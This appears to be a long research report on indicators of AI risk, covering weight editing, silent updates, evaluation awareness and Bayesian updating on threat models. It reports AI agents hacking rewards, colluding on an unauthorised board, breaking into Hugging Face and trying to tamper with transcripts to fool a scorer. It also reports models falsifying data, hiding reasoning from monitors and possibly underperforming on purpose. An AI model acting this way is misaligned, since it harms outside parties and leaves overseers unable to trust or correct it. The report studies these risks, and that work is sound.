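Researchers also reported a 72.5% success rate for SEAL on a small set of simple ARC puzzles. But SEAL was still prone to catastrophic forgetting, with performance on earlier tasks falling considerably as it made further updates, according to El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025). A product that learned this way for months might gradually lose old skills, and possibly the effects of its safety training.

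### Models that edit weights directly

In November 2026, two groups reported that language models could change model weights without conventional training. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra could read and change the weights with Python code and test its edits on practice problems in up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a pattern written by two layers and weakened that pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

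| Measure on Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that ran out of space | 93% | 33.1% |

The share of answers that the edited model finished rose by 60 points, more than enough to account for its 40-point gain on MATH-500. Astra had removed an obstacle to finishing answers and probably added no mathematical knowledge. When the team tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, the MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to Inc. Russia. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in the same article, thinks Astra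 could probably edit them only because its training data included similar experiments by people.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a Qwen model with 27 billion weights edit a copy of itself. The model could read the copy's internal state and run test problems, but the researchers blocked all conventional training. One of its tools weakens what a layer writes in a chosen direction. If $W$ is the layer's output matrix and $u$ the direction, the new matrix is

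$$W' = W - \alpha u u^{\top} W$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the layer's output along $u$ is 5% smaller and otherwise unchanged. In one session, the model compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers and weakened the difference between them. This raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The best result came from a second version of the experiment, in which the researchers' software tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, again mainly because the model finished more of its answers. Every session began from the original weights, so the model did not build on its own improvements. Fan and colleagues write that its accuracy "only rises" over these sessions, but this is because the three submitted edits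 happened to come in ascending order of accuracy.

In another test, the researchers damaged one matrix in a copy of the model until the copy solved nothing. The model found the damaged matrix and brought the copy's accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Its changes to that matrix alone would have brought accuracy back to 55.0%, but it also altered 19 undamaged matrices and didn't detect in its own tests that this made the repair worse. Smaller models did much worse when they edited themselves. A version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

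The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by 26 November. The preprint's experiment tested one family of models, mostly on mathematics, and didn't measure safety. Fan and colleagues want a person to evaluate and approve any new version that a model makes of itself.

Neither experiment produced an agent that learns throughout deployment, because the weights of the model making the edits never changed. But both suggest that a small edit that takes little compute can change behaviour a great deal. This can include safety behaviour, since Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction from the internal state of open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests.

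### How outsiders could detect a silent update

Version labels are the easiest evidence to check, but their meaning depends on the company. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* explains that Anthropic treats a pinned model name as a frozen snapshot until it retires the model, and that it gives at least 60 days' notice before doing so. OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna labels each describe a capability level, and the checkpoint behind a label can change. "Composer 1.5" likewise covered a series of checkpoints.

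Outsiders can also compare a model's answers over time. They send the same prompts every day and test whether the answers still come from the same distribution. Suppose a model chooses one of two answers half the time, and an update raises this to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

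answers from each version. A test at that level also gives a false alarm 5% of the time, or about 18 times in a year of daily testing, so the tester would have to demand stronger evidence and collect more answers.

Comparing whole answers is more efficient than tracking one choice. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this with a test that measures how similar two sets of texts are. They checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers than Meta's published weights did. Closed models have no published weights, so a tester has to compare new answers with earlier ones and can't detect a change made before testing began.

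A product's answers can change without its weights changing, because the company may have altered its hidden instructions or the numerical precision of its hardware. A change in answers also may not reflect a change in ability. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months, but every number in their test was prime. Kapoor and Narayanan tried composite numbers and found that the earlier version called nearly every number prime, while the later one called nearly every number composite. The model's behaviour had changed, but it had probably never been able to recognise primes.

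Tests of knowledge might reveal a new base model, but they would miss updates like Cursor's, which change a model's behavior and add few facts about the news. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tries to date pretraining runs with such a test, by asking models what happened on particular days. Based on the results, it speculates that every Anthropic model since Opus 4.7 came from the same run.

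All these methods can miss a change that appears only in rare situations, just as an average KL divergence can. Separate weights for each customer make changes even harder to detect, because outsiders may have no access to the model.

Audit logs would cover more, because the developer would record when each checkpoint went into use, what data and rewards produced it, its test results, and a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the weights). Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an auditor with access to the company's servers could confirm that the model in use is the one in the log. The auditor couldn't tell from the hash what a change does, so the developer would also have to keep the old checkpoints for later testing. A model as large as Composer 2's base takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a month of five-hourly checkpoints would need about 300 terabytes,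 a small expense for a company that can afford to train them.

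## Experiments and incidents that link training changes to misbehaviour

An updated model can behave better or worse than the one it replaces, so the number of updates or RL's share of compute is weak evidence about risk on its own. Assessing risk also requires linking the change in training to a change in behaviour. Researchers can test for this link by training two copies of a model that differ in one respect, but most such experiments use small models or artificial tasks. Incidents involve real systems but lack a comparison model.

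### From cheating at code to wider misalignment

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaves in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design. The Anthropic team first taught a model about ways to cheat, either through its prompt or by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. They then ran RL in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models, where those cheats worked. Finally, they tested the model in unrelated situations.

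Models that had learned to cheat also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developer's aims. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment. The synthetic documents alone had not caused it, which suggests that the RL was responsible.

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) lists three countermeasures that worked for Anthropic: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting leaves the reward and the cheating in place and changes only what the cheating implies about the model's character, so its success supports the persona account.

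Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because they lack Claude's weights and Anthropic's environments. Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt it with two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. They used about 70,000 synthetic documents and competition programming problems with three built-in loopholes. For comparison, they put other copies of the models through the same RL with the loopholes closed.

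When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to exploit them in most runs, even though the prompt also told them not to. When only the documents described the loopholes, the Olmo models learned to exploit them but the GPT-OSS models didn't. The table shows the results for the Olmo runs that used documents. Its last column is derived from the published rates, assuming the overall score is a plain average of the six tests, as the numbers imply.

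| Model and run | Average rate of misaligned behaviour on six tests | Rate on the test of framing a colleague | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

A single test accounts for much of the effect. A model that often frames a colleague but seldom does anything else wrong falls short of the broadly malicious character that Anthropic's results suggest. The comparison copy of the smaller Olmo also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so that model's high scores are weaker evidence. Unlike in Anthropic's experiment, the documents alone raised the scores of the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS before any RL.

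Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS without the documents, on coding environments that required many different cheats, which the models had to discover themselves. Both models learned to cheat and tried to cheat more often in environments they had not seen before. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, which it also did before the training.

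The pair then tried to provoke broader misalignment. Partway through training, they told the model that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable, so it would have to disobey to earn its reward. Cheating fell briefly, then recovered, and the model's other behaviour hardly changed. Both models did become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on examples of insecure code.

These experiments resemble the test that could separate the persona account from Byrnes's. Anthropic's model changed character, as the persona account predicts. Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated where they could and stayed pleasant elsewhere, which fits Byrnes's view better. But a model with a strong drive for reward would search each new environment for a flaw, whereas these models usually tried one idea and gave up. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file that defined the reward, though they exploited it when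 they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks but had only a slight preference for using them.

The results may differ because synthetic documents teach a model to see cheating as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. A commenter on the post suggests that newer pretraining data may have the opposite effect, because it describes many coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless. If either idea is right, the same RL could produce different characters depending on what the model had read about cheating. Too little training or too narrow a range of tasks could also explain the difference. Another commenter reports that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through RL also failed, so it may happen less easily than published results suggest.

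### Reasoning that stops mentioning the cheat

Some developers avoid scoring the chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to disguise it. Drori and colleagues argue that training on outputs alone can still make the reasoning less informative. Suppose a grader penalises code when it detects a cheat. In half of its attempts, the model states a plan to cheat in its reasoning, and those attempts score 0.4 on average because the resulting cheats are easy to detect. The other attempts average 0.7. Relative to the overall average of 0.55, RL scores the attempts with a stated plan at −0.15 and the others at +0.15. Stated plans therefore become rarer, even though the grader never reads the reasoning. If the model still cheats in subtler ways, the reasoning gives a monitor less evidence of it.

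Golechha and colleagues found a related problem with the KL penalty when they trained the larger Olmo model with no penalty and with a penalty of 0.02. With the penalty, the model more often worked towards an honest solution in its reasoning and then cheated. A plausible reason is that honest-looking reasoning resembles what the reference model would write, so it incurs little penalty, and the model can earn the reward by changing only the final code. If so, limiting drift from the reference model could make cheating harder to see. The finding comes from a few runs, but it is another reason not to treat a low KL divergence as a sign of safety.

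### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compares an early and a late checkpoint from an OpenAI RL run meant to increase capability. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a model misbehaves with probability $m$ when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test, and it is suspicious in a share $a$ of cases, a test will measure

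$$(1-a)\,m$$

If $m$ is 10%, the measured rate would fall from 9.8% to 7.9% between the two checkpoints, even though the model's behaviour outside tests had not improved.

It is unclear how much of the rise was due to RL for capability. Hobbhahn also says that some of the alignment training the two organisations tried at least doubled awareness, so developers can cause the same problem while trying to make a model safer. The researchers detected awareness by reading the chain of thought, so a checkpoint that reasons for longer would have more opportunities to mention a test.

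OpenAI prefers a wider category, metagaming, which covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task. The company says metagaming causes no harm by itself but is a prerequisite for getting round safeguards. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reply, examines the published examples, one of which comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset. That dataset tests what a model knows about its own circumstances, so it is unsurprising that a model would think about the test. The reply also quotes OpenAI's finding that successful reward hacking remained very rare during that stretch of training, so awareness can grow well before cheating does.

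Other evidence suggests that capability training led models to give more weight to the grader's approval, as well as to notice the grader. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that, as capability-focused RL continued, a model relied more on hints about what would earn reward and less on direct instructions. Højmark and colleagues found a similar shift in the o3 checkpoints. These results support each other, but they come from closely related work on OpenAI's models, and other developers' training may have different effects.

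### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

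The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Many agents concluded that their task was one of these and looked for another way to get a passing score. They had already worked out the answers the scorer expected, but thought it would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. According to METR, the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked and, to a lesser extent, to steal answers. OpenAI had not included this transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

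This fits reward-seeking better than eagerness to do the job. An agent that only wanted to complete its task would have had no reason to continue once it was confident the task was impossible. The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, they were always trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

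The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, though. METR suggests they may have learned in RL that scorers don't read chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. If so, training on outputs alone kept the reasoning frank enough for investigators to use, even as the agents learned to falsify the record of their actions.

The main difficulty for this interpretation is that some agents risked their own scores to gather information for the others. Many of them thought they had already been disqualified and had little to lose. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But another called its contribution altruistic, since it would gain nothing from the result. A third cancelled its experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Someone at OpenAI told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain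 cases. So the behaviour was probably partly score-seeking and partly a learned habit of helping other agents. METR didn't assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the report is poor evidence for or against scheming.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours joined the attack, but they were a small fraction of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. If OpenAI launched 20,000, only 6% ever used the board, and those were mostly agents with impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, posted on the LessWrong forum, includes a passage showing that at least one agent found the board and refused to take part. A commenter there criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access.

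About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and describes as highly persistent. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual cybersecurity filters. OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the research model, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs. Until someone does that, we can't conclude from the incident that more RL made the attack more likely, because nobody knows what a model with less RL would have done with the same impossible tasks. OpenAI could give those tasks to earlier checkpoints in a sealed environment, but it has deactivated the research model.

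The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They saw no sign that the agents doing the reading had lied, but could not rule it out.

### Astra's fewer flags and lower visibility

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the move away from imitation simply made models worse. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and removed the last turn of each conversation. Each model then wrote a new last turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object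 to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73, with none at level 4 for either model. These are small numbers. If the flags were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's would be

$$\frac{34}{73}\, e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/34 + 1/73}} \approx 0.31 \text{ to } 0.70$$

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole difference, but the true reduction could be anywhere from 30% to 69%.

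A worse monitor could also produce fewer flags. OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's. The number of flags depends on the number of tasks $N$, the rate of misbehaviour $m$ and the share of it that the monitor catches, $d$:

$$F = N m d$$

If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor would have to catch Astra's misbehaviour at only 47% of the rate it catches Sol's. For example, it might catch 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 42% of Astra's. A drop that large is possible for subtle deception but less likely for acts that appear in the record of what the model did, such as using a service's secret key without permission.

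Stated awareness of being tested explains little of the difference in flags between Astra and Sol. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Even if neither model misbehaved when it suspected a test, this would reduce Astra's flags by only about 7% relative to Sol's. Among cases where neither model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. The same correction is impossible for suspicions the models did not write down.

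OpenAI's other tests score what the models did or told the user, so they depend less on readable reasoning:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol failed | GPT-6 Astra failed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Respecting a warning or a denied request | 64% | 19% |
| Leaving alone a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work without a rule on asking for confirmation | 18.8% | 3.4% |
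| Office work with the rule, as users get it | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These results are the best evidence that Astra really behaves better, at least in situations like these. OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training finished. It designed the planted-target test in response to the Hugging Face attack and says it did not train Astra on similar traps, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. RL can therefore reduce misbehaviour as well as cause it, depending on what the developer rewards or penalises. A higher share of RL doesn't imply that a model will behave worse.

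*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the uneven gains suggest OpenAI had patched particular faults without fixing their underlying cause. It says the failure rate fell to zero on the planted target but only two- or threefold in office work. The office-work figure is correct for tasks with the confirmation rule, but without the rule the rate fell more than fivefold. The post also says that minor flags were almost equally common in both models, whereas OpenAI reports them in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. The uneven gains are still consistent with patching, but they could also arise because a planted target is plainly off limits, while permissions in office work are often ambiguous.

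Outside testers got less favourable results. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked open-source software outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. Astra also often considered that the environment might be fake, and the Institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour.

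Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra secretly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that Astra already does this on safety-related tasks it dislikes. His suspicion is informed, but he offers no measurement there to support it.

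Both readings are therefore partly right. Astra probably breaks explicit rules less often than Sol, but its remaining misbehaviour is probably harder to detect. The evidence is strongest for actions that leave an obvious trace and weakest for sabotage that looks like an honest mistake.

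## How far each indicator should change beliefs about risk

GPT-6 Astra broke explicit rules less often than its predecessor but was harder to monitor, so anyone who follows the indicators needs a way to combine conflicting evidence. Probability theory shows how far each piece of evidence should change their beliefs and makes some common mistakes easy to spot, though it can't supply the beliefs they start with.

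### From kinds of training to a probability

How likely a threat model is depends on how developers build advanced AI. If $T$ means that the threat model is right, and $D_1, D_2, \dots$ are the possible kinds of development, then

$$P(T) = \sum_i P(T \mid D_i)\,P(D_i)$$

The kinds must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. The figures below, for scheming, are imaginary and only show the arithmetic.

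| Kind of development | Chance that advanced AI comes this way | Chance of scheming if it does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models shaped mostly by imitation | 50% | 10% | 5 points |
| Language models shaped mostly by reward | 40% | 25% | 10 points |
| A new method with little imitation | 10% | 50% | 5 points |

The total is 20%. Suppose new disclosures about RL compute move 20 percentage points from imitation to reward. Belief in scheming then rises by

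$$0.20 \times (0.25 - 0.10) = 0.03$$

to 23%. The rise depends on the gap between 10% and 25% as much as on the disclosures. Someone persuaded by the persona account of Marks and colleagues might put scheming at 12% for models shaped mostly by reward, and the same news would then add only 0.4 points. Byrnes would assume a much larger gap. The two could agree on every figure for RL compute and still disagree about the risk, so a good experiment on what RL does to a model's aims would help more than another estimate of RL's share.

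### One update, and why foreseen trends matter little

Evidence can also bear on a threat model directly. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after someone observes $E$:

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E \mid T)\,P(T) + P(E \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}$$

Start from 20%, and suppose an indicator would rise 60% of the time if the threat model is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. If the indicator rises, the new probability is

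$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.36} \approx 33\%$$

If it doesn't rise, the probability falls to $0.08/0.64 = 12.5\%$. Before anyone looks, the chance of a rise is 36%, so the average of the two results is

$$0.36 \times 33.3\% + 0.64 \times 12.5\% = 20\%$$

which is the starting belief. This holds for any evidence. A person who expects next year's figures to make them more worried on average should already be more worried today.

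A trend that everyone foresees should move beliefs very little when it arrives. Suppose continued growth in RL was 98% likely if the threat model is right and 95% likely if it is wrong. Someone who gave the threat model a 20% chance of being right should raise that to only 20.5% after seeing the growth, whereas a halt would have lowered it to 9%.

### Counting one cause three times

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, $P(E \mid T)/P(E \mid \text{not } T)$. In the example the ratio is 2, which makes the odds 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

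Three indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would together multiply the odds by eight and raise a 20% probability to 67%. This calculation is correct only if the indicators are independent of each other, both when the threat model is right and when it is wrong. RL compute, spending on environments and the volume of rollout data are far from independent, because all three largely reflect a single decision to do more RL.

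To avoid the error, ask how surprising the second figure is to someone who has already seen the first. If RL compute has a ratio of 2 and the other two add only 1.2 and 1.1, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 2 \times 1.2 \times 1.1 = 0.66$$

or about 40%. Indicators that look unrelated can overlap too. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the growing importance of post-training among the reasons to expect latent reasoning. Someone who has already taken account of RL's growth should therefore be a little less surprised by a rise in opaque serial depth, and should update less on it.

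### Seven indicators and three threat models

The ratings below are illustrative judgements based on the experiments and arguments in earlier sections. "Slight" means multiplying or dividing the odds by at most 1.3, and "moderate" means by 1.3 to 2. A slight increase would raise a 20% belief to at most 25%, and a moderate one would raise it to at most 33%. The rows overlap, so multiplying their factors together would count some evidence twice.

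| If this rises | Reward-seeking | Scheming | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL's share of compute | Up, moderate. o3's behaviour came to depend more on the grader | Up, slight. Reward may shape more of the model's aims | Unclear. It depends on how varied the tasks are |
| Number of RL environments | Up, slight. There are more flawed scorers to exploit | Up, slight. Long tasks train long-range planning | Down, moderate. Variety exposes accidental goals |
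| Model-written data | Up, slight. Students copy teachers that learned from reward | Detection only. Filters can miss traits that pass between related models | Unclear. The text has fewer bad characters but also less human variety |
| Drift from the base model | Up, slight. Some of the drift follows the scorer | Unclear. Drift could erode hidden aims as well as good ones | Up, slight. Human habits guide less of the behaviour |
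| Reasoning outside text | Detection only. Thoughts about the grader may go unwritten | Up, slight, and harder to detect. Long plans need not pass through text | Detection only. The mistaken goal is harder to read |
| World models trained on video | Up, slight. Agents can exploit errors in a simulation | Down, slight. Video teaches less about AI training and oversight | Up, moderate. Goals may match scenes instead of human concepts |
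| Weight updates after release | Up, moderate. Composer found flaws in its live reward | Detection only. An audit may cover an older model | Down, slight. Feedback corrects visible mistakes |

Growth in the number of training environments could reduce goal misgeneralisation by making office tasks more varied, as varied levels did in Langosco and colleagues' video game. It could also increase reward hacking, because each new task comes with a scorer that may have a flaw.

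Drift from the base model is ambiguous evidence about scheming, because both good and bad aims can be fragile. Redwood Research argues in a post that drift will tend to carry an aligned system away from alignment, which is a very specific state, but that covert misalignment is a very specific state too. A schemer has to keep its hidden aim, its knowledge of when to hold back and its good behaviour in training, and further training could disturb any of these. How far a model has drifted is therefore less informative about scheming than what the training rewarded.

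A threat can look less likely even after an indicator rises. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes models such as DeepSeek-R1, which can plan over many steps, have a lot of knowledge about AI training and sometimes hack their rewards. In 2022, the author might have given such models a non-negligible chance of scheming. But their written reasoning showed no sign of it in ordinary training environments, even for R1-Zero, which nobody had trained to make its reasoning look harmless.

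How reassuring that silence is depends on how readable the reasoning is. Suppose a schemer would give itself away in writing with probability $d$, and an honest model would never look like a schemer. After the model shows no trace of scheming, a belief of 20% becomes

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{1 - 0.2\,d}$$

This is about 5% if $d$ is 80%, and 17% if $d$ is only 20%. A fall in monitorability can therefore more than triple a reader's concern even if the models' aims stay the same, because a lack of evidence is no longer very reassuring. This is what "detection only" means in the table. Astra's short reasoning probably lowers $d$, so a clean transcript from Astra should reassure people less than one from R1-Zero did.

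### Published forecasts

Researchers have published more forecasts about which methods developers will use than about how dangerous each method would be. Carlsmith's 25% estimate for scheming is an exception because it is conditional on a specific training recipe. Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, also estimates about 25%, but for the first AIs that can make top human experts obsolete, however they are trained. The two estimates therefore don't show agreement about any particular kind of AI.

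Greenblatt stresses that it matters how much of this uncertainty we will resolve by key points in the future. A belief of 25% could stay near 25% until such systems arrive, or it could have a one-in-three chance of rising to 65% and a two-in-three chance of falling to 5%, which also averages 25%. In the second case, it would make sense to prepare plans for both outcomes, because we will probably have enough evidence to choose between them.

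The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold have forecasts of when AI models will use latent reasoning. Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had only 13 forecasters. The two Manifold markets, *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* and *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, are also small. All three forecasts predate Astra's release.

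| Question | Forecast | Site |
|---|---|---|
| When will the public first get a model with latent recurrence? | Median June 2027, middle half from September 2026 to September 2028 | Metaculus |
| Will the best language model reason in latent space? | 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028, 65% by January 2029 | Manifold |
| Will at least one leading reasoning model do so? | 38% by January 2027, 50% by July 2027, 54% by January 2028, 87% by January 2030 | Manifold |

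If the best model uses latent reasoning, then at least one leading model does, so the first event can't be more likely than the second. Yet for January 2028, the market probability is higher for the first. The markets differ in wording and date, but differences of a few points between them mean little.

Definitions matter more. A design counts in the second Manifold market only if an internal state can pass through part of the network any number of times without becoming a token. GLM-5.4 would probably not count because it runs some layers exactly twice, but Astra might if OpenAI can freely raise the number of loops.

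*My AI Predictions for 2027* takes the opposite view, forecasting that in 2027 language models will still reason in text and people will broadly agree that the models have plateaued. On this view, imitation and text remain important because the existing method stalls, and any danger from hidden reasoning would come later, from whatever method replaces it.

Few people say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is an exception. Its author thinks so large a gain is very unlikely, but he would radically shorten his forecasts if he came to believe it. He defines the gain as Anthropic being indifferent between its current AI help and having every technical employee do four hours of work each hour, without tiring, but with no AI. Stating this in advance stops a forecaster from deciding afterwards that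 the evidence was unimportant.

### How much warning the indicators give

Most of the seven indicators describe large developers, so they would miss a new method that began in a university or a small company. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that developers spent most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They now have the hardware, so a frontier laboratory that adopted a method from elsewhere could quickly give it as much computing power as its best existing models. That would leave people outside the laboratory little warning.

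Competitors might soon follow. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* predicts that if latent reasoning made AI meaningfully more capable, every AI company would adopt it as soon as someone had dealt with the immediate behavioural problems. That would leave little time to learn from the first company's mistakes.

Regular reviews help only if they are frequent enough. Suppose a new method takes four months to go from a promising prototype to wide use inside a company, and outside reviewers visit every six months. The chance that a visit falls within those four months is $4/6$, or 67%. If AI shortens this period to two months, the chance drops to 33%.

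### METR's study of Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks of work. Long extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) show that Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pretraining and RL, computing power figures, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

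METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people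 put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. The polls don't come close to establishing the fourfold gain that the Redwood author described.

The main index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on vaguer work. The baseline period may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, METR thinks it could be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

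Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, accepts that AI is now an important input to AI research but finds almost no evidence of AI planning and building its own successor. People probably specified most of the well-specified tasks. It also notes that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but that laboratories have enormously increased the compute they use to run models for research. This is a fair objection to calling the effect self-sustaining, since progress that depends on ever more spending could slow when spending does, but a weaker one to METR's estimate of the current pace.

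For the threat models, the study mostly changes the amount of warning. It gives no direct evidence that Anthropic's models have worse aims. But at twice the old pace, six months between reviews would contain as much progress as a year used to, and across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 it would contain about 8 to 18 months' worth. Alexander's rule gave a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years. If invention sped up as much as the benchmark scores, those three years would hold six years of research, and the chance would become

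$$\frac{6}{6+9} = 40\%$$

That is probably too high, because nobody can specify the invention of a new method well in advance, and METR measured well-specified tasks.

Outsiders also see the acceleration late. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Anthropic's public estimate, which left out these models, had been 1.7. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could fit one sudden improvement followed by a return to the old rate, but the internal models don't fit that pattern.

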